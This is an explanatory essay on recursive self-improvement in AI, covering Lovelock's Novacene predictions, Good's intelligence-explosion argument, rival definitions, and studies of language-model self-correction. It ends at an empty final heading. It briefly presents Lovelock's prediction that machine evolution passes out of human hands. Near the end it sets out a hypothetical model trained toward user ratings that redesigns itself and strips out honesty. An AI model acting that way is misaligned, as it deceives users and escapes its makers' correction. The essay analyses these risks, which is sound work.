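# Recursive self-improvement of AI: could machines that correct their own faults rapidly outpace their designers?

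## Lovelock's claim and the argument behind it

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves AI systems, which then do more or better work in the next round. People have argued since the 1960s about whether this process could run far ahead of the engineers who started it. One of the bolder predictions came from James Lovelock (1919–2022), an English chemist and inventor best known for the Gaia hypothesis, in which living things and their surroundings form a single self-regulating system that keeps the Earth habitable. In the month he turned 100, he published *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* (2019), written with Bryan Appleyard. "Novacene" is his name for a coming age in which electronic beings replace humans as the most intelligent life on the planet.

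Lovelock called these beings cyborgs. In a passage published as Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he wrote that they will have "designed and built themselves", starting from the AI that people have already made, and will soon be "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us". In another extract, included in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he wrote that the new life "will be able to improve and replicate itself", and that "Errors in these processes are corrected as soon as they are found." In his account, natural selection gives way to "much faster intentional selection". He concluded that the evolution of cyborgs "may soon pass from our hands".

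Under natural selection, random copying errors in genes produce variants, and a harmful variant disappears only as its carriers leave fewer descendants, which can take many generations. A designer who can see the fault can change the plan so that the next copy comes out right. This seems to be what Lovelock meant by intentional selection, though he thought Darwin's theory would still apply to cyborgs. In an interview, BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he said some things would be "changed deliberately, but it's still evolution", and the organism with the most progeny would still succeed.

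In Lovelock's sentence about errors, "these processes" are improvement and replication, so he meant faults in how the cyborgs build themselves, not every mistake they might make about the world. He also said how quickly they would correct faults, but not how quickly they would find them. A bug in a computer program can go unnoticed for years and then take ten minutes to fix. If most faults are like that, correcting them as soon as they are found gains rather little.

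Lovelock also used "cyborg" in an unusual sense. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960, and most people now take it to mean something part flesh and part machine. Lovelock used it for an organism as self-sufficient as a human being "but made of engineered materials", of any size from a microbe to an elephant. Meehan Crist, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, takes this to mean silicon-based, with no flesh. Lovelock confused matters when he told BBC Science Focus that cyborgs would be "biological entities" that had given up neurons for something faster, but the book's definition is the one that fits the rest of his argument.

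### What persuaded him, and why he expected peace

A series of game-playing programs from Google DeepMind convinced Lovelock that the new age had already begun. The first, AlphaGo, beat a professional player of the board game go in October 2015. It combined machine learning with a search through possible moves and drew on human input. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which did not use that input. AlphaZero played only against itself, and within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess). At chess it searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the best conventional program, and Lovelock interpreted the difference as a form of intuition. In an extract reproduced by Peter Fisk, he credits AlphaZero with autonomy and superhuman ability, and sees in it "something close to absolute autonomy from its human makers".

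That last description goes too far, because AlphaZero improved its play but not its learning procedure, which DeepMind's engineers had designed and the program could not alter. Games also differ from most problems in that the rules determine who won, so the program always gets a correct judgment of its result. Anything that judges an answer or a change is a verifier, whether it is a test, a proof checker, a person or another model. AlphaZero is good evidence of how fast a machine can correct itself when it has a perfect verifier, but weak evidence that a machine can design its own successor.

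Lovelock's second example was the processor in a mobile phone. No artisan could build anything so intricate by hand, so such devices, he wrote, already "design themselves" to a significant extent. In another line from the book, which Slashdot quotes, he dates the start of the Novacene from "the need to use computers to design and make themselves". The example shows that people depend on software to design chips, which is a much weaker claim than that the software can work without people. Nobody could lay out a modern chip without software, but the engineers of 2019 still decided what the chip was for, ran the software and threw away the layouts they disliked.

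For the pace of change he leaned on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Crist quotes him as expecting the big steps to come in "a few years, then a few months and, finally, in a few seconds", and objects that the growth of chips has lately shown signs of slowing. There is another problem, which would remain even if chips had kept to schedule. A quantity that doubles every two years takes two years over every doubling, the tenth as much as the first. For doublings to arrive in months and then in seconds, something has to keep shortening the doubling time, and Moore's law has nothing of that kind in it. (Lovelock's separate estimate, that electronic thought would run about 10,000 times faster than animal thought, concerns the speed of a single mind and not the rate at which minds improve.)

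Lovelock did not expect any of this to end in war. "Gaia will keep the peace," he wrote in the Nautilus passage. The sun is slowly growing hotter, and organic life keeps the Earth cool by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air. Electronic beings could in theory withstand 200°C, but Lovelock held that on an ocean planet anything above about 50°C makes the whole environment corrosive, which would destroy them too. He therefore expected them to look after the organic world out of self-interest.

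Even in this peace, cyborgs would regard humans much as humans regard plants, and Lovelock thought that in the long run "organic Gaia will probably die". His argument also gives cyborgs a stronger reason to protect forests and plankton than to protect people. Crist notes that it is not at all clear why the cyborgs would need humans to control the climate. When BBC Science Focus asked him why they would, Lovelock replied that the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", but he also expected cyborgs to be thousands of times more intelligent than humans.

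### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's name for it

The basic argument is much older than *Novacene*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

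The philosopher David Chalmers presents this as the basic argument in *The Singularity* (2010), and he and others have since made it more rigorous. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. Nobody did, which is evidence that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but weaker evidence against his view of what would happen after it.

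Good's argument assumes a machine that already beats every person at everything, including machine design, so its first step is very short. Lovelock started from a program that played board games. He needed to explain how such a program could lead to the machine Good assumed, but he did not.

Good had a name only for the result of this process. The name for the process, "recursive self-improvement", came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. The glossary of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the phrase to a later chapter that Yudkowsky published in 2007.

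The idea has since moved from speculative writing into the publications of AI companies. In a passage Cunningham quotes, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June 2026: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable". They added that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Reactions were mixed. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw in Anthropic's account "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

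### How people build a model

Judging any of this requires some knowledge of present AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers make general-purpose systems, which can write, program and answer questions, whereas AlphaZero could only play games. The core of such a system is a model, a large network of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. A leading model has many billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. In training, a program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

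In the first and longest stage of training, a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Later stages, together called post-training, use worked examples, human judgements and exercises that a computer can mark to train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that progress over 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains had come largely from making models bigger.

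In a limited sense, then, every such model is made by correcting errors. But people choose the examples and the measure of error, and the weights normally stay fixed once training ends. A model can detect and correct a mistake in its answer, but it remains liable to make the same mistake later unless somebody trains it further or gives it notes to consult.

A model on its own takes in text or images and produces text or images. To get work done on a computer, it needs a scaffold, an ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a procedure to follow. Together, the model and scaffold can act as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight. For instance, a coding agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. Because the scaffold is code, an AI that can program can rewrite it in minutes. Changing the model's weights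 takes another round of training, and building a new model from scratch takes much more.

Much of the cost of all this is compute, meaning computing work, which has three uses. Training compute is used to make a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the finished model for customers or the company's own staff.

The second item is larger than outsiders tend to think. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went into the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% in 2024 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest was spent on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training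 data, and models that were never released. Inference was a separate expense, which Epoch AI, a research group, estimates at $1.8 billion for OpenAI in the same year, based on press reports.

These are estimates of spending, with wide error bars. Experiments also keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the split in computation is probably less lopsided. Even so, these companies appear to spend several times more on finding out what works than on building the final model.

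A researcher who has an idea for, say, a better mixture of training data writes the code, or has an agent write it, and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. While she waits for results, jobs crash and she has to find out why. She must then decide whether a small difference between the two models is real, whether it would survive in a model a hundred times larger, and whether to claim more time on machines that her colleagues also want. The ideas that get through go into bigger trials, often called derisking runs, before the company uses them in a final training run. Writing code is only part of this job, and writing it faster doesn't shorten the wait for experiments to run.

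### The steps the claim needs

Set against this background, Lovelock's few lines turn out to contain at least six claims:

1. A machine can find its own faults, including those its makers missed.
2. It can rewrite itself to remove them, whether in its scaffold, its weights or the design of its successor, without breaking something else.
3. It can do its designers' research. Repair only brings a design up to what its makers intended, and going further takes new ideas and experiments to test them.
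4. The gains compound. Each improvement helps with the next by more than the next has become harder to find.
5. The cycle turns fast, so that a round of improvement takes far less time than human engineers would need for it.
6. The machines pass the people who built them, even though those people will have better tools as well.

Lovelock asserted these steps without arguing for each one. Crist complains that the book contains no citations and classes it as speculation. That is fair, and Lovelock more or less concedes it by often writing "maybe" and "perhaps". Of the evidence he gave, AlphaZero bears on the first step, although the hard part is already settled by the rules of the game. The phone chip bears loosely on the third step and Moore's law on the fifth. He offered no evidence for the fourth, although without it improvement fades out no matter how quickly the machine corrects its faults.

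None of the six guarantees the others. A machine might correct every bug within a second and still stall because it lacks new ideas. It might take over all of its designers' research and find that each advance takes twice as much work as the one before. Or it might overtake its designers slowly, over decades, without an explosion.

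## What counts as recursive self-improvement

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived. At about the same time, OpenAI reported "early signs" of it in today's systems, in a line quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*. The two companies may agree on the facts, because people use the phrase to mean very different things. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that "self-improvement" alone could mean revising an answer, training on self-generated data, an agent rewriting its own code, or a system carrying out AI research.

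### From a corrected answer to an explosion

Suppose a model adds up a column of figures, checks the total, notices that it skipped a row and corrects the sum. The user gets a better answer, but the model hasn't changed. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) judge such cases by which object changes, regardless of whether the model or an outside tool noticed the mistake. Even if the user keeps the corrected sum, the agent is no better unless the correction also changes something reusable, such as its weights or scaffold.

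If developers train the model on thousands of corrected sums, it will skip fewer rows from then on. That is a lasting change, but a model that is better at sums is not thereby better at improving models. Liu and colleagues use the word "improver" for the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them, chooses among them and puts them in place. In their notation

X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ),

where X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback and I is the improver at version k. A system can go through a thousand versions of X with the same I throughout. Recursion in the full sense begins when I also changes for the better. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a test: does a change that the system keeps alter how it produces the next one?

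A program that gets better at improving programs may still do only a small part of AI research. *ReSI* (2026) mentions STOP, which uses a language model to improve other programs. STOP's makers also used it to improve itself. But people had trained the language model, and they still decided what was worth improving.

Handing all of AI research to machines does not guarantee that it speeds up, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research "automatable" once AI can make technical advances on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could reach that point and keep its researchers anyway. Cunningham's catalogue of definitions includes Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which start lower, with "adequacy", when machines can just barely keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs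 would slow the field more than removing all the humans, and at "supremacy", removing the humans would raise output. A laboratory that had reached only adequacy could automate everything and get slower. A laboratory with excellent automated researchers could also get slower if each new idea took much more work to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues object that Good left out this possibility when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines designing machines.

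Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. It doesn't require full automation, since a fixed staff with fast-improving AI tools could in principle achieve it. It can also be slow. If capability grew by 2% a year and that rate rose to 3% over a century, progress would be accelerating, but this would hardly be an intelligence explosion, which usually means a very rapid rise.

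Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a stricter sense, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Capability that grew by 10% in one year, 20% in the next, 30% in the year after, and so on would not qualify. It would eventually outgrow any steady exponential, but it would still be finite on every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a family of growth curves that accelerate without reaching infinity. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and thinks models that contain one must stop matching reality before the date on which they reach it.

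### Rival definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early definition of a seed AI did not specify how much improvement the word "recursive" required. His 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* explains this using the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The friend has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, so he will make $100,500 a year indefinitely. For his income to compound, he must keep reinvesting the interest.

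Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is to give the friend some money and see how much his earning power rises. It rises noticeably if he invests half of any money he finds, but hardly at all if he buys $100 of bonds a year regardless. The equivalent for AI would be to give researchers a much better model and measure how much faster they improved the next one.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments. He argued that if recursion means accelerating growth, it is an open question which systems have it, and that a loop of factors that encourage one another may or may not accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither of these. He meant a process whose accumulated output determines its speed, and he accepted that such a process can stall.

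Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, similarly requires that a system "gets better at getting better". But he adds that theorists expect a true case to escape diminishing returns, which puts the disputed conclusion into the definition. A machine that redesigned itself ten times and then found no further improvements would not count as recursively self-improving. Elsewhere in the paper he allows that the number of useful rewrites may have an upper limit, which fits badly with this expectation. LessWrong's wiki entry *recursive self improvement* also builds in the disputed conclusion, saying that each step brings exponentially more improvement.

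In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They separately describe a future in which AI does most of the development and the gains compound, but people still set the directions and judge the results. They think AI development is probably heading toward this second future, which they don't call full recursive self-improvement.

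A month earlier the company had reported signs of "AI contributing to speeding up" AI research, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as recursive self-improvement. Cunningham records that Clark has since named the two senses, using "maximalist" for an AI that designs its successor on its own and "prosaic" for a compounding speedup of the laboratories. The maximalist definition doesn't require the successor to be better, so a system that built one exactly as good as itself, with no help, would meet it.

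Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" "very inclusively". His definition applies whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. This suits a mathematical study of possible outcomes, since it assumes none of them. It also means that recursive self-improvement began years ago, so news that it has started is not very informative. Ord's minor examples include AI that found better training algorithms in 2016.

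Cunningham and colleagues find the term "recursive self-improvement" too inconsistent to be useful, and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as a growth rate that rises with the level of technology when outside inputs are held fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a related approach, using a "reproduction number" for improvements and a threshold that does not depend on any particular level of intelligence. The advantage of using a growth rate is that people can try to measure it. But no company will freeze its hiring and chip purchases to run the test, so economists have to infer the answer from models.

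A definition based on acceleration also leaves out who is in control. A laboratory steered by people and one run entirely by machines would count equally if their progress sped up by the same amount. Lovelock predicted both that cyborgs would improve very fast and that their evolution would pass out of human hands, so neither Favaro and Clark's definition nor Cunningham and colleagues' covers his whole claim. The most useful general definition is the broad one between them, in which the systems improved in each round do more or better work in the next. It leaves open how much humans contribute and what the eventual growth rate will be.

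### Five hard cases

Three conditions distinguish recursive self-improvement from other changes in most cases. The change has to last beyond the task at hand, the next version has to inherit it, and the improver has to get better at making improvements.

| Case | Does the change last? | Does the next version inherit it? | Does the improver improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Yes | Yes | In speed, and soon not at all |
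| AlphaZero's self-play | Yes | Yes | Partly: better practice games, same learning procedure |
| A model given longer to think | No | Only if developers train on the results | No |
| An AI that designs chips for its successor | Yes | Yes | Only if the new chips make the successor a better designer |
| Human science | Yes | Yes | Its methods and tools do, its brains hardly |

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and a good one makes the resulting program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can process its own code. Yampolskiy supposes a gain of 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, or about 24% together, with further gains falling to zero after a few more passes. The compiler makes a program do the same thing in less time, so the faster version uses the same optimization techniques as the slower one.

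AlphaZero is harder to classify. Each round of self-play supplied training examples for the network that played the next, so each improvement changed how the program produced the next one. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this route "memetic", meaning that one generation's output becomes material for the next. They distinguish it from "genetic" improvement, in which AI systems produce better code and designs for their successors, and they note that AlphaZero's genetic setup stayed fixed. Yampolskiy would exclude AlphaZero because he requires the potential to replace the original algorithm altogether. Favaro and Clark's wording also excludes it, because AlphaZero got better at go without human help but never designed a successor. It seems fair to call this a real loop of self-improvement, though the program's design was fixed and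 it could not improve beyond perfect play.

Giving a model longer to think uses more inference compute. Yampolskiy holds that adding memory or a faster processor doesn't count, because the system becomes no better at improving itself. To count, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory rather than just buy more of the existing type. But developers can select the best of what a model works out with extra thinking time and train the next model on it, a process that starts to resemble AlphaZero. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that this is already happening.

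In his essay, Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's chip engineers would slow down if they had only computers from 1998, and how much they would speed up with computers from 2018. He guessed hardly at all, with a doubling taking perhaps seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and pay more.

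He then imagined that the engineers were software running on Intel's chips, and that their factories and instruments sped up to match. In that case, chips six doublings ahead would make research 64 times faster. An AI that designs its successor's chips is closer to these imaginary engineers than to the real ones, because it runs on the kind of product it designs. But the factories do not speed up with it, and Genewein and colleagues list today's AI-assisted hardware design among the weak loops that still need people.

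In human science, students inherit their teachers' results, and new instruments and statistical methods make later discoveries easier. Yampolskiy does not call this self-improvement, because the scientists "remain unenhanced". Genewein and colleagues lean towards counting it, since they treat culture and the division of labour as the main ways in which human cognitive ability has grown in recent history. They remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, however many books he owned. The disagreement is about whether the improver is the brain alone or the brain together with the stored knowledge and economic support it relies on. The evidence on acceleration is clearer, since steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort.

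### What the "self" is

The same uncertainty about boundaries affects AI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and argues that where people draw a system's boundary affects what they can understand about its abilities. Something has to generate the signal that guides improvement, and something has to change that signal. Salvaggio compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the echoes break up into noise, which happens quickly.

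Yampolskiy questioned what stays the same if a system replaces most of its code at every generation, and half-seriously proposed the name "Recursive Source-code Improvement" to avoid the problem. Genewein and colleagues reply that they mean "self" "in a purely structural way". The process refers back to itself, whether or not a single being persists throughout, and they would accept "recursive auto-improvement" as an equally good name. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to include AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, provided that one specifies how much people do and at which points in the loop.

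That reply settles the puzzle about identity but not Salvaggio's question. If the boundary includes a whole company, with its staff, data centres and investors, then the company was improving itself before it had any significant AI. If the boundary contains only a file of weights, nothing improves itself, because the file does nothing until somebody runs it. Any useful boundary lies somewhere between these, and a claim of self-improvement means little until its author says what comes from outside the boundary.

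Cunningham and colleagues state which inputs they hold fixed. In their baseline model, human labour and compute come from outside the loop. In a fuller model, AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute, so compute becomes part of the loop. The same machines could therefore reach self-sustaining acceleration under the second model but not the first.

Lovelock's boundary excludes people and their judgement of whether a change is an improvement. AlphaZero could be judged by the rules of a game, but a machine that redesigns itself has no such rules and would need some other way to recognise its own faults.

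## Whether a machine can find and correct its own faults

A model that skips a row in a sum and then corrects the error has done four tasks. It detected that the total was wrong, located the missing row, repaired the sum and confirmed that the new total was correct.

A model that is good at detecting its errors is not necessarily good at correcting them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 school maths problems each and kept the answers they got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 27% when Li asked it to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. A model can correct an error it hasn't noticed because working through the problem again sometimes produces a different answer. Li tested the models only on their wrong answers, so a model that rejected every answer would have scored 100% on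 detection. The correction figures also leave out any right answers that the models would have changed to wrong ones when asked to check their work.

A model that locates its error badly can become less likely to fix it. When Li had the models identify their faulty step and retry with that hint, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15% and Haiku's from 29% to 13%. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight of its 30 errors with a hint and five without. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, got better results by having models write one distinct step at a time. A model then named its first wrong step, went back to the point just before it and continued from there. Three stronger models judged whether it had gone back far enough to remove the first error. Retries that removed the error were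 right 2.7 times as often as those that left it in place.

### When checking is easier than producing

A system may be able to recognise its own mistakes, because checking an answer often takes less skill than producing one. Anyone can confirm that a finished sudoku obeys the rules, even if filling in the grid took an hour. A model that is better at checking answers than producing them can write many answers, keep those it judges right and train on them.

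Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the size of the advantage the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f, filtered by g) − J(f)

In self-improvement, the same model writes the answers and checks them. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers it writes. If 40% of all its answers are right and 46% of those it keeps are right, the gap is six percentage points. A checker that kept answers at random would have a gap of zero on average, however many it threw away.

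The researchers drew 128 answers to each question from models of various sizes and had models grade them. On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing by most methods of checking, while larger ones closed a growing share of the gap between their accuracy and a perfect score. The contrast was sharper on four-by-four sudoku grids. The largest Qwen-2 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 9% of its attempts right, and keeping only the ones it approved raised that by 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, which suggests they couldn't check the grids well enough, even though checking a sudoku is easy in theory.

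On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size. A model needs the same knowledge to check who wrote a novel as it needed to answer, so rereading its answer doesn't help if it lacks that knowledge.

Song and colleagues also paired different models as writer and checker. A stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, since a stronger writer's errors are harder to spot. So a system that gets better at producing answers needs a better checker to maintain the gap. The researchers then repeated the cycle, training each version of a model on the answers it had approved. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, in both small and large models. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the checker rejected some correct but unusual ones. But no new information entered this loop, so a system that ran experiments between rounds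 would not face quite the same limit.

### The arithmetic of repeated correction

Whether correction pays depends on how many right answers it spoils as well as how many wrong ones it fixes. Let a be the share of answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that one round fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. After one round,

a′ = a + r(1 − a) − d·a

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and its checker leads it to fix 30% of its wrong answers and spoil 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it fixes nine of the 30 wrong ones and spoils seven of the 70 right ones, so 72 are now right. The next round adds only 1.2 points because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. If r is the share of wrong answers fixed in each round and d is the share of right answers spoiled, accuracy approaches r/(r + d), where gains and losses cancel.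 Here that limit is 75%. If both rates are 15%, the first round lowers accuracy from 70% to 64%, and further rounds lower it towards 50%.

| Fixes | Spoils | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 70% | 72% | 73.2% | 73.9% | 75% |
| 15% | 15% | 70% | 64% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 79% | 85.3% | 89.7% | 100% |

A round of correction raises a system's accuracy, a, only if r/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where r is the fraction of wrong answers it fixes and d is the fraction of right answers it spoils. A system that is right 70% of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 19, and at 99% it has to exceed 99. A checker that helps a mediocre system can therefore make an excellent one worse, so correction stops helping unless the checker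 improves too.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split each rate into a part for detection and a part for repair. The 30% might come from a checker that flags 60% of wrong answers and a repair step that fixes half of those. The 10% might come from false alarms on 20% of right answers, half of which then come out wrong. Halving the false alarms would raise the limit from 75% to 86%, even if repair got no better. These figures assume constant rates, but in practice a system tends to fix its easy errors first, so r usually falls.

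### Models marking their own work

In early experiments, models that tried to correct their own answers scored worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside help. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. Because it started with so few wrong answers, it would have had to fix them at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones to keep its score from falling. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

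Earlier papers had reported gains from similar methods. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to experimenters who had used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. When the loop was stopped this way, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. But this makes d zero, and on a multiple-choice test even a model that guessed at random would improve if it could keep guessing until it was right.

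Training a model to correct itself can work better than asking it to check its answer again. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a Gemini model that scored 52.6% on competition maths at its first attempt and 41.4% at its second. It corrected about one in ten of its wrong answers but changed three in ten of its right answers to wrong ones. After they trained it on pairs of wrong and corrected answers, along with right answers to leave alone, it stopped making useful changes and scored 55% on both attempts. The model also got worse at correcting its current mistakes, even as it got better at correcting those in the fixed training set, because training had changed the mistakes it made.

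Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model practised on its own fresh mistakes, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. After this training, its second attempts scored 4.4 points higher than its first, instead of 11.2 points lower. The model had no help in the final test, but it had learned to check itself from a separate program that compared every attempt with the correct answer during training.

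Models also react differently to an error depending on whose text it is in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. In one example, a model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but left the claim alone when it stood in its own reply. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

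The self-correction blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning, so they corrected errors in their own text roughly a third as often as the same errors in a user's text.

The models seem to have had the knowledge they needed, because adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since the polished answers that people write for models to imitate rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, showed little or none. But planted errors may exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took real errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Most real errors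 went unnoticed whether they appeared as the model's own or as someone else's.

Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025 and early 2026. One task was SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Other tasks came from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions. Their counts give the rates below, along with the limit each pair would lead to if both rates stayed constant.

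| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84% | 25% | 3% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34% | 16% | 27% | 37% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was excellent at checking logical formulas, but on the reasoning puzzles it made right answers wrong at nearly twice the rate it fixed wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro did much better on the same puzzles, which suggests that stronger models are better at leaving right answers alone. Even so, its expected gain from unlimited rounds of self-correction is only about four points.

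Models still have trouble confirming that a repair is correct. In Samanta and colleagues' tests of eight models, all smaller than the leading ones, an unaided loop of checking and revising fixed 10.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the right ones. At those rates, the loop raises accuracy for a model that starts below about 73% and lowers it for one that starts above. With each further round, the checker became worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop. This is probably partly because an answer leaves the loop once the checker approves it, so the right answers that remain tend to be the kind it misjudges.

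### Faults with an outside test and faults without one

A system that never changes a right answer to a wrong one can in principle reach 100% accuracy through repeated correction, however slowly it makes repairs. A reliable outside test comes close to preventing such changes. An AI can run a new version of a program against a set of tests and keep the old version unless the new one passes. In mathematics, a proof checker mechanically confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Neither test relies on the judgement of the system that wrote the code or the proof. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a valid proof may establish a slightly different theorem from the one people wanted.

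Lovelock's cyborgs could check a copy of themselves against the plan it was built from, but they could not use that plan to judge whether a change to it was an improvement.

An outside test of a judgement, such as whether a research question deserves a year's work, may come years later or never. A model that reviews such a decision has little besides its own opinion to rely on, and it may change the decision for no good reason. Stav and colleagues saw something similar in the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess certain words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

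A flawed goal is even harder to correct, because the system judges its own changes by that goal. Suppose a company wants a model that gives sound advice, but training produces one that aims for high ratings from users. If this model redesigns itself, it will judge each new version by its ratings. A version that told users unwelcome truths would score badly, so the model would treat honesty as a fault. Better detection and repair would only help it remove that honesty faster. The model might understand that its makers wanted sound advice, but that alone would not give it a reason to change.

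One could instead give the system the goal of doing what its makers intend, so that any departure from their intent counts as an error by its own standard. That would help, but the system would still have to work out what they intend, and its own checks could miss a mistake in how it does so. Liu and colleagues see a similar danger in any mismatch between the evaluation criteria and the real objective, since such a mismatch can steer the whole improvement process away from its purpose.

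### How a faulty test produces apparent progress

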